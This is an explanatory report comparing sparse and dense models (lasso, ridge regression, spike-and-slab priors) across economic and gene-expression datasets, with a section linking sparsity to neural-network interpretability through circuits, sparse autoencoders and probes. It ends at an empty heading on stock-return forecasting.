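# Sparse and dense models, and whether interpretable explanations hold out of distribution

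## Sparse models, dense models and what it means to leave the training distribution

A sparse model is a statistical model in which most coefficients, weights or features are exactly zero, so its output depends on only a few inputs. In a dense model, most or all of the inputs contribute, usually with small weights. The choice between them arises when there are many possible inputs and limited data, such as thousands of genes and a few hundred patients, or a hundred economic indicators and a few decades of figures. One advantage of a sparse model is that a person can read it. For example, a doctor can check whether the five genes in a rule make biological sense, but could not do the same for five thousand.

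Researchers face the same choice when they study neural networks. To explain how a language model arrives at an answer, they often look for a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour, or for a few internal features that track one concept. A small explanation is easier to check than a large one, but it may fit the network only on the examples used to find it. So for any sparse model or explanation, we need to know how much its small size raises or lowers accuracy, and whether it still holds on inputs unlike those it came from. Linear regression is a good place to start because we can work out both by hand.

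### Lasso and ridge regression

Suppose there are $N$ observations, each with an outcome $y_i$ and $p$ predictors $x_{i1},\dots,x_{ip}$, all centred so that their averages are zero. A linear model predicts $y_i$ by the weighted sum $\sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j$. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that make the sum of squared errors smallest. When $p$ is large relative to $N$ it fits the noise along with the signal, and when $p$ exceeds $N$ it has no unique answer. Two standard remedies add a penalty for large coefficients. The lasso minimises

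$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \Big(y_i-\sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|,$$

and ridge regression minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \Big(y_i-\sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2.$$

The number $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts usually choose it by cross-validation. They fit the model with each candidate $\lambda$ on part of the data, measure its error on the rest, repeat with other parts left out, and keep the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error.

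The penalties look alike but behave differently near zero. If the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$ and stops at zero, while ridge regression divides every coefficient by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, least-squares coefficients of 2 and 0.3 become 1.5 and 0 under the lasso, which drops the second predictor, and about 1.33 and 0.2 under ridge regression. A stronger ridge penalty would shrink both coefficients further but never make either exactly zero.

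A sparse model can be at least as accurate as a dense one. The textbook *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* describes a dataset of 349 cancer patients, with 15 classes of tissue and measurements of 4,718 genes. A lasso classifier used 254 of the genes and misclassified about 10% of patients in cross-validation. A standard support vector classifier that used every gene misclassified 13%.

### The bet on sparsity

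Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman's "bet on sparsity" is a rule of thumb for problems of this kind. It recommends a method that suits sparse problems, since "no procedure does well in dense problems". *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* explains the rule in terms of data per parameter. If $p$ far exceeds $N$ and every coefficient matters, there are too few observations for any method to estimate them all. If only $k < N$ coefficients are nonzero, the lasso can estimate them reasonably well, even if the analyst does not know in advance which ones they are.

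In a regression with 10,000 observations and a million candidate terms, if all the coefficients come from a bell curve, ridge regression is the best method available and still does badly. If only 1,000 are nonzero, ridge regression also does badly, but the lasso can do well. *Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2012) shows in theory that the error in a dense problem often vanishes as data accumulate only if the ratio of parameters to observations falls to zero, whereas in a sparse problem it may vanish even if that ratio grows without limit.

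Bien (2016), in *The simulator*, compared the lasso with ridge regression on artificial data with 200 observations and 500 predictors. He varied the number of nonzero coefficients from 1 to 80 and scored each method by the squared distance between its coefficients and the true ones. The lasso was far more accurate when few coefficients were nonzero. Ridge regression was slightly more accurate when many were, though neither method did particularly well. The exercise is a software demonstration with five random draws per setting, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact numbers. That pattern suggests that assuming sparsity loses little accuracy when the assumption is wrong.

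The slogan is too strong as a general statement. It holds when the predictors are unrelated, because the data must then determine each coefficient separately. But real predictors are often correlated. If a few common causes drive all of them, a dense model only has to estimate the effects of those causes, which can take far fewer observations than there are predictors. *On Ridge Estimation in High-dimensional Rotationally Sparse Linear Regression* (2024) points to a similar condition, that ridge regression may predict usefully only when a few directions have clearly larger variance than all the others.

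The statistician Gelman (2013) questioned the premise, asking what the bet can mean in social science, where, as he sees it, "no coefficient is zero". A sparse model can still be a useful approximation there, but its zeros come from the method and aren't evidence that the dropped variables have no effect.

### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Tibshirani's statement of the bet, which Gelman quotes, says that the truth must be sparse "in some basis", meaning in some system of coordinates. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2017), a study of whether six economic datasets favour sparse or dense models, gives a simple example. The first principal component of a set of predictors is the weighted sum of them that varies most, for weights of a fixed overall size. Suppose only this component matters for the outcome. The model then has one nonzero coefficient in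 coordinates that have the component as an axis. In the original coordinates, the same model makes identical predictions but has a nonzero coefficient for every predictor, because the component mixes them all.

Nearly every pixel of a photograph is nonzero, but a wavelet transform rewrites the image as a sum of small localised waves. In one megapixel example from *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*, keeping only the 25,000 largest wavelet coefficients makes hardly any visible difference.

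*On Ridge Estimation in High-dimensional Rotationally Sparse Linear Regression* notes that rotating the axes leaves the prediction error of ridge regression unchanged. This is because a rotation preserves the sum of squared coefficients, which ridge penalizes. The lasso penalizes the sum of absolute values, which a rotation can change, so it can give different predictions from the same data in different coordinates.

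Analysts often choose coordinates without thinking about it. Suppose a regression includes a variable for region, and four of the five regions have the same effect while the fifth's is 3 units higher. The analyst leaves out one region as the baseline and gives each of the others a coefficient. Only one coefficient is nonzero if the baseline is one of the four similar regions, but all four are −3 if it is the fifth. The least-squares predictions are the same either way.

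Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how far such choices move published estimates that rely on a sparse selection of control variables. One case concerned whether wartime deaths among semi-skilled white soldiers opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. The estimated effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on how they removed redundant columns from the data, a spread of over three standard errors. The least-squares estimate stayed at 0.12 throughout. They also proved that sparse coordinates are rare. After randomly rotating the axes of a sparse model with $p$ predictors, the chance that it remains even approximately sparse is roughly $p^{-p/4}$, which is below $10^{-21}$ for 50 or more predictors.

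Nobody rotates axes at random, but the figure roughly indicates how much a claim of sparsity depends on how the data were recorded. Giannone and colleagues add that every linear model has a rotation that makes it sparse, so asking whether a model is sparse only makes sense if the coordinates were fixed beforehand.

### New data, later data and changed data

A model's error on the data used to fit it is a poor guide to its error on other data, so researchers also test models on data not used for fitting. The phrase "out of sample" covers all such tests, but they differ a good deal in what they can show.

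In a held-out test, the researcher splits one dataset at random, fits the model on one part and measures its error on the other. Both parts come from the same distribution, so any regularity in the fitting data is also in the test data, including accidents of data collection. A good score is evidence that the model has not fitted noise, but it does not measure how the model performs when one of those regularities breaks.

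Forecasters fit a model on data up to some date and test it on later data. The economy may have changed in between, and usually nobody knows by how much. A model that stays accurate over decades of such forecasts has passed a harder test than a random split. If it fails, it is hard to tell whether the model had fitted noise or the economy had changed.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data from a different distribution than the fitting data, such as records from another hospital, text in another language, or much longer inputs. The difference may be in the inputs alone or in the relation between inputs and outcome. For a model of house prices fitted on small houses, applying it to mansions changes the inputs, while a new property tax changes the relation between a house's features and its price. A model can perform well under one of these changes and fail under the other, so a claim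 that it "generalises out of distribution" is incomplete unless the researcher specifies which change was tested.

### Two worked examples

Let the outcome be $y=x_1$, with no noise. In the training data, a second predictor $x_2$ is identical to $x_1$, and both have variance 1. They could be readings from two thermometers side by side in a room whose temperature determines the outcome. The lasso penalty depends on $|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|$, so, as *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* points out, every split of a positive weight between the two predictors is equally good. A sparse solution keeps only one of them, and the training data give no reason to prefer $x_1$. For a given total weight, the squared penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, so ridge regression gives each a weight of $1/(2+\lambda)$, which is about 0.5 for small $\lambda$.

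Now suppose someone moves the second thermometer elsewhere, so that $x_2$ becomes independent of $x_1$ with the same variance. A model with weight $w$ on $x_1$ and $1-w$ on $x_2$ has error $(1-w)(x_1-x_2)$ and mean squared error $2(1-w)^2$. This is 0 for the sparse model that kept $x_1$, 2 for the one that kept $x_2$, and about 0.5 for ridge regression. Always predicting the average outcome would give 1, which is better than the sparse model that kept $x_2$. If the sparse model was equally likely to keep either variable, its expected squared error is 1, twice that of ridge regression.

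Spreading the weight across copies of $x_1$ is a hedge that weakens as the number of copies grows. With nine copies instead of one, each of the ten predictors gets a weight of about 0.1, and the error rises to 0.9 when all nine copies stop tracking $x_1$. The sparse model is the better choice if other evidence shows that $x_1$ is the cause.

In the reverse example, the task is to estimate a hidden factor $f$ with variance 1 from ten predictors, each equal to $f$ plus independent noise of variance 1. All ten are equally informative, so there is no single right predictor. The best estimate from one predictor is half its value, with an average squared error of 0.5. The best estimate from all ten gives each a weight of $1/11$, and its error is also $1/11$, or about 0.09, because the separate noises partly cancel.

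Suppose one predictor then turns into noise unrelated to $f$, with the same variance as before, which is 2. The model that rests on it alone now has an error of $1+\tfrac14\cdot 2=1.5$. For the dense model the error is

$$\Big(\frac{2}{11}\Big)^2+\frac{9}{121}+\frac{2}{121}=\frac{15}{121}\approx 0.12,$$

where the terms stand for the share of $f$ that the estimate now misses, the noise in the nine sound predictors and the noise in the broken one. Had a different predictor broken, the sparse model would have stayed at 0.5. The dense model stays below 0.5 until a sixth predictor breaks.

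| Case | Model | Squared error in training | Squared error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | sparse, kept $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Identical copy | sparse, kept $x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| Identical copy | ridge regression | about 0 | about 0.5 |
| Hidden factor | one predictor, which breaks | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hidden factor | all ten, one breaks | about 0.09 | about 0.12 |

The hidden-factor case is a small version of a model that Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025) propose for gene-expression data in *Bad estimation, good prediction*. In their model, a few unobserved variables, such as shared biological pathways, drive both the measured genes and the outcome, and the true regression coefficients can be nonzero for every gene. They prove that the lasso can still predict well, with an error bound that falls as the number of genes grows. This is possible because the bound depends on the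 sum of the absolute coefficients, not on how many there are. For the ten predictors, that sum is $10/11$, and it stays below 1 however many predictors one adds.

In a simulation with six variables in two correlated groups, Bratsberg and colleagues compared the lasso with the elastic net, which blends the lasso and ridge penalties. The lasso predicted new data better, but the elastic net's coefficients were closer to the true ones. They also cite a breast-cancer dataset in which several different sets of 70 genes predict survival equally well. Accurate prediction from a sparse model is weak evidence that the chosen variables are the ones that matter. Nor does it show that the model will stay accurate if a chosen gene later stops tracking its pathway.

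### Explaining the world and explaining the model

The thermometer example also separates two questions that people confuse when they ask whether an explanation is right, namely whether it matches the model and whether it matches the outcome. Two formulas could explain the sparse model that kept $x_2$: "the output is $x_1$" and "the output is $x_2$". On the training distribution, both match the model and the outcome perfectly, so no test there can tell them apart. Once $x_2$ no longer matches $x_1$, the first formula still predicts the outcome with error 0 but misses the model's output by 2, while the second predicts the model's output perfectly but misses the outcome by 2.

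Accuracy is how well a model matches the world. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the original model computes, including its failures. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) treats them as different kinds of judgment. A faithful explanation describes the model, but trust in the model has to come from how well it has matched the phenomenon. Scientists often also want a reason to believe that a structure recovered from the model exists in the world, and the paper argues that this judgment is separate from both. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023), a review of attempts to link what networks represent to human concepts, found the literature ambiguous about whether it aimed to understand the model or the domain. Some statisticians use "explain" more strictly, and *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011)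 reserves the word for causal explanation.

Whether an explanation is faithful to a model is easiest to see where the model fails. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) found that a small language model tracked nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Averaging should weaken the signal in long lists, and the model did choose the wrong bracket in them. An explanation that predicted the correct bracket every time would have matched Python's rules but not the model's behavior.

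### Terms for the inside of a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers think produces one behaviour. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit as a set of nodes, such as individual neurons, connected by edges, which are nonzero weights.

Researchers often find circuits by pruning, which means removing parts of the network while keeping its performance on a chosen task. To remove a part, they usually ablate it by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. A circuit is sufficient if the network can still do the task when they ablate everything outside the circuit, and necessary if the network fails at the task when they ablate only the circuit. Sufficiency is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a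 faithful circuit must also reproduce the full network's mistakes.

The lasso recipe does not automatically carry over to deep networks. *Rapture of the Deep*, a survey by Gribonval, Riccietti and colleagues, points out that penalizing absolute weights does not always produce zeros there, and stresses the role of rescaling. In many networks, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so the size of a single weight means little.

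A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for sparsity in the activations instead. It is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a longer vector $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat a=W_d z+b_d$. Training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_k |z_k|,$$

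a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

An SAE uses the same penalty as the lasso, but it learns its coordinates, the columns of $W_d$, while optimising for sparsity instead of having them fixed beforehand. This can produce sparsity artefacts, which are patterns caused by the sparsity penalty and not by the network under study. The parallel with regression is loose because an SAE must find one set of coordinates that works for a huge number of inputs, and such a set is not guaranteed to exist.

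To build a linear probe, researchers record a model's activations on labelled examples and train a linear classifier on them to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful. The classifier might compute $\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$, where $a$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. A probe on the raw activations is dense, while one that reads a handful of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents is sparse. Either kind can learn the wrong property if two properties always occur together in the training set. For example, if all the harmful requests are rude and all the harmless ones are polite, the probe may detect rudeness instead of harm. Researchers can find out which it detects only by testing it on polite harmful requests or rude harmless ones.

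## Six economic datasets: do a few predictors forecast as well as many?

Economists who forecast growth or share prices often have a hundred or more candidate predictors and only a few hundred observations. Economic theory rarely tells them that only a handful of the predictors matter. Giannone and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2021) wanted to estimate whether few or many do, rather than build in a sparse answer by choosing the lasso or a dense one by choosing ridge regression. They fitted a model that can be either sparse or dense to six datasets that other economists had already used for prediction.

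### A prior that allows both answers

The model is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown coefficients, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior. Giannone and colleagues used a spike-and-slab prior. After rescaling all predictors to variance 1, they assumed that each coefficient $\beta_i$ satisfies

$$\beta_i\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{with probability } 1-q,\\ \sim N(0,\sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q,\end{cases}$$

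where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcome. The spike is the lump of probability at exactly zero, and the slab is the bell curve for the other coefficients. The number $q$ is the expected share of predictors in the model. If $q$ is close to 0 the model is sparse, and if $q=1$ it is ridge regression. The number $\gamma^2$ controls shrinkage, since a small $\gamma^2$ keeps the nonzero coefficients close to zero.

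$q$ and $\gamma^2$ are separate parameters, and the data determine both. This matters because, with many predictors, a model that cannot shrink its coefficients can avoid fitting noise only by dropping predictors. It would then look sparse even if many predictors mattered.

The prior on $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For $\gamma^2$ they worked indirectly, with a uniform prior on

$$R^2=\frac{qk\gamma^2}{qk\gamma^2+1},$$

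where $k$ is the number of candidate predictors. This is roughly the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain. Take $k=100$ and $R^2=0.5$, so that $qk\gamma^2=1$. If $q=1$, then $\gamma=0.1$, and if $q=0.05$, then $\gamma\approx 0.45$. The same explanatory power can come from a hundred small coefficients or from about five that are over four times as large. The posteriors for the six datasets typically showed this trade-off, with a higher $q$ going together with stronger shrinkage.

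### Checks on artificial data

Giannone and colleagues first used artificial data to check whether their method would report a dense model even when the true model was sparse. Each dataset had 200 observations and 100 correlated predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 had nonzero coefficients. Together the predictors explained 5, 25 or 50% of the outcome's variance. For each of the nine combinations, they generated 100 datasets and recorded the most probable value of $q$.

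When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the estimates clustered around the true share of predictors that mattered, even when all 100 did. When the predictors explained only 5%, the estimates clustered at zero even for dense data. The method therefore errs towards sparsity when signals are weak, which makes a dense result on real data more convincing. It also recovered the true share when the noise had occasional extreme values and a changing variance, and when the coefficients weren't drawn from a normal distribution.

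The share of predictors the lasso kept was close to the true share only when few predictors mattered and they explained a lot. When all 100 mattered, it kept far too few. For a fixed total effect, having more active predictors makes each coefficient smaller, and the lasso sets small coefficients to zero even if the predictors are useful together. The comparison used a penalty from a theoretical formula. Cross-validation usually picks a weaker penalty and keeps more variables, so the size of the error partly reflects the use of that formula.

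Giannone and colleagues found one setting in which the spike-and-slab model can give the wrong answer. It arises when a few active predictors correlate strongly with a large group of inactive ones that correlate little with each other. A weighted sum of the inactive predictors can then stand in for the active ones, so the posterior may favor a dense model even though the true model is sparse. They doubt that this counts as a failure, because the two models make nearly the same predictions, but it is a failure for a reader who wants to know which variables matter.

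### What the six datasets look like

| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Posterior of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 economic indicators | 659 months, 1960–2014 | peaks near 0.23 |
| Economic growth by country, 1960–1985 | 60 country characteristics | 90 countries | favours the full set |
| Return on US shares above Treasury bills | 16 financial and economic indicators | 68 years, 1948–2015 | peaks at 1, but nearly flat |
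| Monthly returns of individual US firms | 144 indicators built from 36 characteristics | about 1.4 million | peaks at an intermediate value |
| Change in murder rates by US state | 284 controls | 576 (48 states, 12 years) | very close to 0 |
| Court rulings for owners whose property the government took | 138 characteristics of the judges | 312 (12 circuits, 26 years) | favours the full set |

The murder data come from a well-known debate about whether legal abortion later reduced crime. The model always includes the abortion rate and selects among 284 controls. This is the only one of the six datasets for which the posterior concentrated on a sparse model. The square of income appeared in 65% of the models drawn from the posterior, another control in about 10%, and the rest much more rarely.

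Industrial production is a more typical case. The data are fairly informative about how many predictors to use, but much less informative about which ones. A $q$ of 0.23 suggests a moderately sparse model, with about 30 of the 130 predictors. If 30 particular indicators mattered, they would appear in nearly every draw and the other 100 would almost never appear. Instead, different draws contained different sets, and no indicator was consistently absent. Many of the indicators carry similar information, so one can replace another with little effect on the forecast.

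Giannone and colleagues also looked at what happens if the analyst insists on a small $q$. Some predictors are then regularly included and others regularly excluded, a clearer pattern than before. They call this the "illusion of sparsity", in which the analyst assumes a small model, finds one, and takes the result as evidence for the assumption. In this report's terms, it is a sparsity artefact. Even with a small $q$, some doubt about the chosen predictors remained.

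### Accuracy of the forecasts

In this model, the posterior for model size is itself a forecasting record. Let $s$ be the number of predictors. The uniform prior on $q$ makes every size equally likely in advance, so

$$p(s\mid y)\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},s).$$

Each factor is the probability density that models of size $s$ assign to the next outcome, given the earlier ones. A size has a high posterior if models of that size would have predicted the sample well, one observation at a time.

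Giannone and colleagues also ran a conventional held-out test, refitting the models on part of the data and scoring them on the rest. For industrial production, they fitted the models to data from the 1960s and predicted 1970, then added a year and repeated this 45 times. They treated the two financial datasets in a similar way. For country growth, they fitted the models to a random half of the countries and predicted the other half, 100 times. For the murder and court data, they combined the two designs.

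The main method tested was Bayesian model averaging, which averages the forecasts of all the models, weighted by their posterior probability. The comparison also included averages restricted to models with at most 5 or 10 predictors, the single most probable model within each limit, ridge regression, and many variants of the lasso and other selection methods. Some lasso variants kept 5 or 10 predictors, while others set the penalty by cross-validation or by formula.

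Except on the murder data, averaging only the small models gave worse forecasts than the full average, though the differences were slight for the overall share market. Picking a single small model usually gave even worse forecasts. A few of the lasso variants and other selection methods beat the full average, but only slightly. On the court rulings, ridge regression's probability forecasts scored well because they were spread wide, but its point forecasts were less accurate.

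The full average uses larger models than a single lasso model does, and it combines many of them. Combining forecasts tends to help whatever the size of the models, so the gap between the full average and the lasso overstates the benefit of density alone. A fairer comparison is between the full average and the averages of models capped at 5 or 10 predictors, which were also usually less accurate. The full average is also no easier to interpret than ridge regression, since it mixes a great many models with different predictors.

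As a last check, they compared the full average with the single model that turned out to do best on the test data.

| Outcome | Gap in average log score (×100) | Extra squared error of the full average |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 7.13 | 25.24% |
| Country growth | 9.71 | 29.35% |
| Overall share market | 8.09 | 15.95% |
| Returns of individual firms | 0.02 | 0.03% |
| Murder rates | 1.42 | 4.65% |
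| Court rulings | 12.16 | 45.30% |

Giannone and colleagues consider the full average fairly close to the best model, especially on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The full average's squared error is 25 to 45% higher, which looks large, but part of the best model's lead is luck. They chose that model from a large pool by its results on the test data, and nobody could have picked it in advance. The table also doesn't show whether the best models were small or large, so the gaps don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a dense model.

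### How much depends on the prior

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, reran the analysis on five of the six datasets, leaving out the one on individual firms. They suspected that the bell-curve slab pushes the result towards density. If the slab is narrow, including a predictor with a tiny coefficient gives almost the same fit as leaving it out, so the predictor appears in many draws. In the data on the overall share market, for instance, two predictors appeared in 46% and 44% of draws with coefficients centred on zero.

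To test this, they added two columns of random numbers to each dataset. For the murder data, the model included these columns in only 1.6% and 3.9% of draws. The figures were between 12% and 21% for industrial production and the court rulings, 56% and 55% for country growth, and 71% and 48% for the share market. One of the random columns was the third most frequently included of the 18 predictors of share returns.

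A uniform prior on $q$ gives each predictor a 50% chance of inclusion before the analyst sees any data. The inclusion rates of about 50% therefore mean that the data barely changed that probability, which is unsurprising with 90 countries or 68 years of returns. So a posterior that includes most predictors is weak evidence that most predictors matter. Fava and Lopes tried only one pair of random columns per dataset, so the exact rates could easily differ with another draw.

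They also replaced the bell curve with a t-distribution, which allows more very large coefficients. With the heaviest tails they tried, only 7 of the 130 predictors of industrial production appeared in more than half of the draws, few enough that an economist might well call the model sparse. But most of the 130 were already below 50% under the bell curve, so the change is smaller than it sounds. For the court rulings, the number of predictors above 50% fell from 106 of 138 to 30. Giannone and colleagues had tried a mixture of a wide and a narrow bell curve and reported results similar to their original ones.

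In a simulation with the dimensions of the share-market data, where 3 of 16 predictors mattered, both priors selected the right three when noise was low. With data this scarce, the choice of prior affected the results at a higher noise level. The bell-curve prior included two irrelevant predictors more than half the time, while the heavy-tailed prior left out one of the real ones.

Fava and Lopes agree that nobody should assume sparsity without evidence, and they do not claim that the economy is sparse. Their result weakens the claim that these datasets are dense more than it weakens the warning against sparse models. Their experiments concern which predictors the model includes, so they do not affect the capped models' forecasting losses.

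### Recoding the one sparse case

The results for the murder data remained sparse under every prior Fava and Lopes tried. Kolesár and colleagues used a closely related version of the data to test how reliably a lasso-based method estimates the effect of abortion on crime. The method uses the lasso to choose control variables and then estimates the effect with those controls held fixed.

Their table of controls has 303 columns, 9 of which are redundant because the others already determine them. An analyst has to delete 9 columns and can choose them in about 3 trillion ways. The choice doesn't change the least squares estimate. But for murder, the lasso-based estimate ranged from −0.225 to −0.061 depending on which columns were deleted, with a standard error of about 0.15. The point from which a variable is measured before it is squared is also arbitrary, and varying it moved the estimate between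 −0.338 and 0.128, so even the sign depended on the coding.

Across their three applications, recoding of this kind could move estimates by two standard errors or more. Changing the baseline category is one such recoding, and its effect varies widely. In a study of moral values and votes for Donald Trump, changing the baseline categories alone moved the estimates by only a third to a half of a standard error.

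They also tested sparsity directly. If only a few controls matter much, the lasso should fit the data almost as well as least squares with every control, and the two methods should give similar estimates of the effect. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three studies, including at least two of the three crime rates.

These are estimates of an effect, not forecasts. A forecast needs only the weighted sum of the predictors to be about right, but an estimated effect can be badly off if the lasso drops a control related to both abortion and crime, even one that adds little to the forecast. The murder data can therefore be sparse enough for prediction but not for estimating a causal effect. Kolesár and colleagues recommend least squares unless there are nearly as many controls as observations. Under simple assumptions about the noise, when the number of controls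 is 20% of the number of observations, assuming sparsity can shrink the standard error by at most about 11%.

### Why different small sets can predict about equally well

In the hidden-factor model of Bratsberg and colleagues, many small sets of variables contain enough information about the hidden causes to predict well. The lasso picks one such set, and slightly different data could lead it to pick a different one.

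They checked this by fitting a lasso model, deleting every variable it had chosen, and fitting a new model to the rest, repeating the process for five rounds. If the first set contained the variables that mattered, accuracy should drop sharply in the second round. In a simulation with 100 observations, 10,000 predictors and three hidden causes, the prediction error rose only from 0.152 to 0.165 in the second round, and reached 0.279 by the fifth.

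They repeated the exercise on tumour samples from 289 breast-cancer patients, using 4,948 genes to predict whether the cancer would spread within five years. They scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient whose cancer spread above one whose cancer did not, and is 0.5 for guessing.

| Round | AUC of the lasso | AUC of the elastic net |
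|---|---|---|
| First | 0.654 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.675 | 0.678 |
| Third | 0.593 | 0.666 |
| Fourth | 0.521 | 0.661 |
| Fifth | 0.516 | 0.649 |

The lasso's second set of genes had none in common with its first, yet predicted at least as well. A biologist who took the first set to be "the genes that matter" could not have explained why the second worked too. But good substitutes ran out quickly, and by the fourth round the lasso's predictions were close to chance. In these data, the claim that disjoint sets predict equally well holds for only two sets.

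In the first round, the elastic net kept 859 genes on average and the lasso kept 26. The elastic net was more accurate in every round, and its fifth set of genes was about as accurate as the lasso's first. The smaller model was again somewhat less accurate, but a clinic may still prefer it because the test would need far fewer measurements.

Economic data have a similar structure, because output, employment and orders all rise and fall with the business cycle. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 finding by De Mol and colleagues that the lasso predicted about as well as ridge regression, but that its choice of predictors was unstable. This fits the results for industrial production, where it was clearer how many predictors were useful than which ones. It also suggests that the accuracy lost through sparsity depends on the method. A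 hard limit of five predictors can discard useful information that a lasso with a well-chosen penalty would keep.

### Sparse forecasts in recessions

All these tests average over many periods or places, but a forecaster may care more about the few unusual periods. Huber, Koop and Onorante (2019), in *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models*, tracked the accuracy of sparse and dense forecasts over time, including during the recession of 2008 and 2009.

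Their model is a vector autoregression, which predicts each of several economic series from the recent past of all of them. The coefficients can also drift from quarter to quarter. With 20 series and two quarters of past values, it has 820 coefficients before any drift, so it overfits easily. They estimated it with priors that shrink the coefficients, and then added a step that sets small ones to zero. In an ordinary regression, that step replaces an estimate $\hat\beta_j$ with

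$$\operatorname{sign}(\hat\beta_j)\,\max\!\Big(|\hat\beta_j|-\frac{1}{\hat\beta_j^2\,\|X_j\|^2},\;0\Big),$$

where $\|X_j\|^2$ is the sum of the squared values of predictor $j$. A coefficient becomes zero if $|\hat\beta_j|^3\le 1/\|X_j\|^2$. For a predictor with variance 1 and 100 quarters of data, the cut-off is about 0.22, and coefficients well above it hardly change.

They applied the step separately to every draw from the posterior. Each draw gives a sparse model, but different draws drop different coefficients, and the final forecast averages over them. This success for sparsity therefore did not produce a single small model that someone could read. In the large model, only one coefficient linking past values to the three series of interest remained in every draw. It connects the one-year Treasury rate to the Federal Reserve's policy rate.

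The forecasts covered US output, inflation and the policy rate from 1997 to 2017. The figures below show the typical error in forecasting output one quarter ahead, relative to that of a large model with constant coefficients. They are for one of the five shrinkage priors tested.

| Series in the model | Shrinkage only | Shrinkage, then small coefficients set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.532 |
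| 8 | 0.618 | 0.489 |
| 20 | 0.844 | 0.530 |

Sparsity helped the large model, with 20 series, a lot and slightly hurt the small one, with 3. Most of the benefit in the large model came from undoing the harm of adding so many series, since its sparse version did no better than the dense version of the small model. The sparse model with 8 series was the most accurate of the six. But at four quarters ahead, sparsity made the large model's forecasts of output worse, raising the relative error from 0.497 to 0.542.

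The sparse models' advantage in probability forecasts grew during expansions and shrank in recessions, when the dense versions tended to do better. A probability forecast assigns a probability to each outcome, so it can be overconfident as well as centred on the wrong value. Huber and colleagues suggest that the sparse models lost ground in recessions because they were overconfident. Setting coefficients to zero removes the uncertainty about them, which narrows the range of likely outcomes in the forecast.

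A small calculation shows how much this can lower a forecaster's score. Suppose two forecasters make the same central prediction, growth of 0, but one gives it a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1.5. In a calm quarter with an outcome of 0.5, the more confident forecaster's log score is higher by about 0.34. In a crisis quarter with an outcome of −4, it is lower by about 4.0, which cancels the gains from about twelve calm quarters.

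The central predictions of the real models fit this account. In 2008 and 2009 all the models' errors jumped, but those of the sparse models with 8 and 20 series rose slightly less than those of their dense counterparts. The sparse models did worse at estimating how bad things might get, which is often what a central bank most wants to know, but that doesn't mean they forecast worse overall in recessions. The evidence is thin because the test period contains only two US recessions.

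### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still supports shrinkage in macroeconomics. Chi and colleagues used a large set of economic and financial indicators to predict the full range of possible US unemployment rates one month ahead, with both linear models and neural networks. Shrinkage was essential for accuracy, while allowing for nonlinear relations added little. They attribute the preference for dense models in macroeconomics to how strongly economic series move together. They note that sparse methods have done well elsewhere in economics, for example in building stable investment portfolios. Giannone worked on both this study and the earlier one, so this is not an independent check. Chi and colleagues also did not account for later revisions to the data or differences in when figures come out, both of which complicate real forecasting.

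Sparsity helped in Shang and Woźniak's (2026) *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity*. They forecast ten US economic and financial series with a model in which the size of the shocks switches between regimes, such as calm and turbulent periods. They gave the model more regimes than they expected it to need and allowed some to stay empty, so that the data determined how many it used. Its forecasts were at least as good as those from stochastic volatility, in which the size of shocks changes continuously and which had usually performed best. However, the sparsity is in the volatility regimes. The model still uses the past of all ten series to predict each one, so its success is not evidence that a few predictors would have been enough.

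## Forecasting stock returns with thousands of parameters

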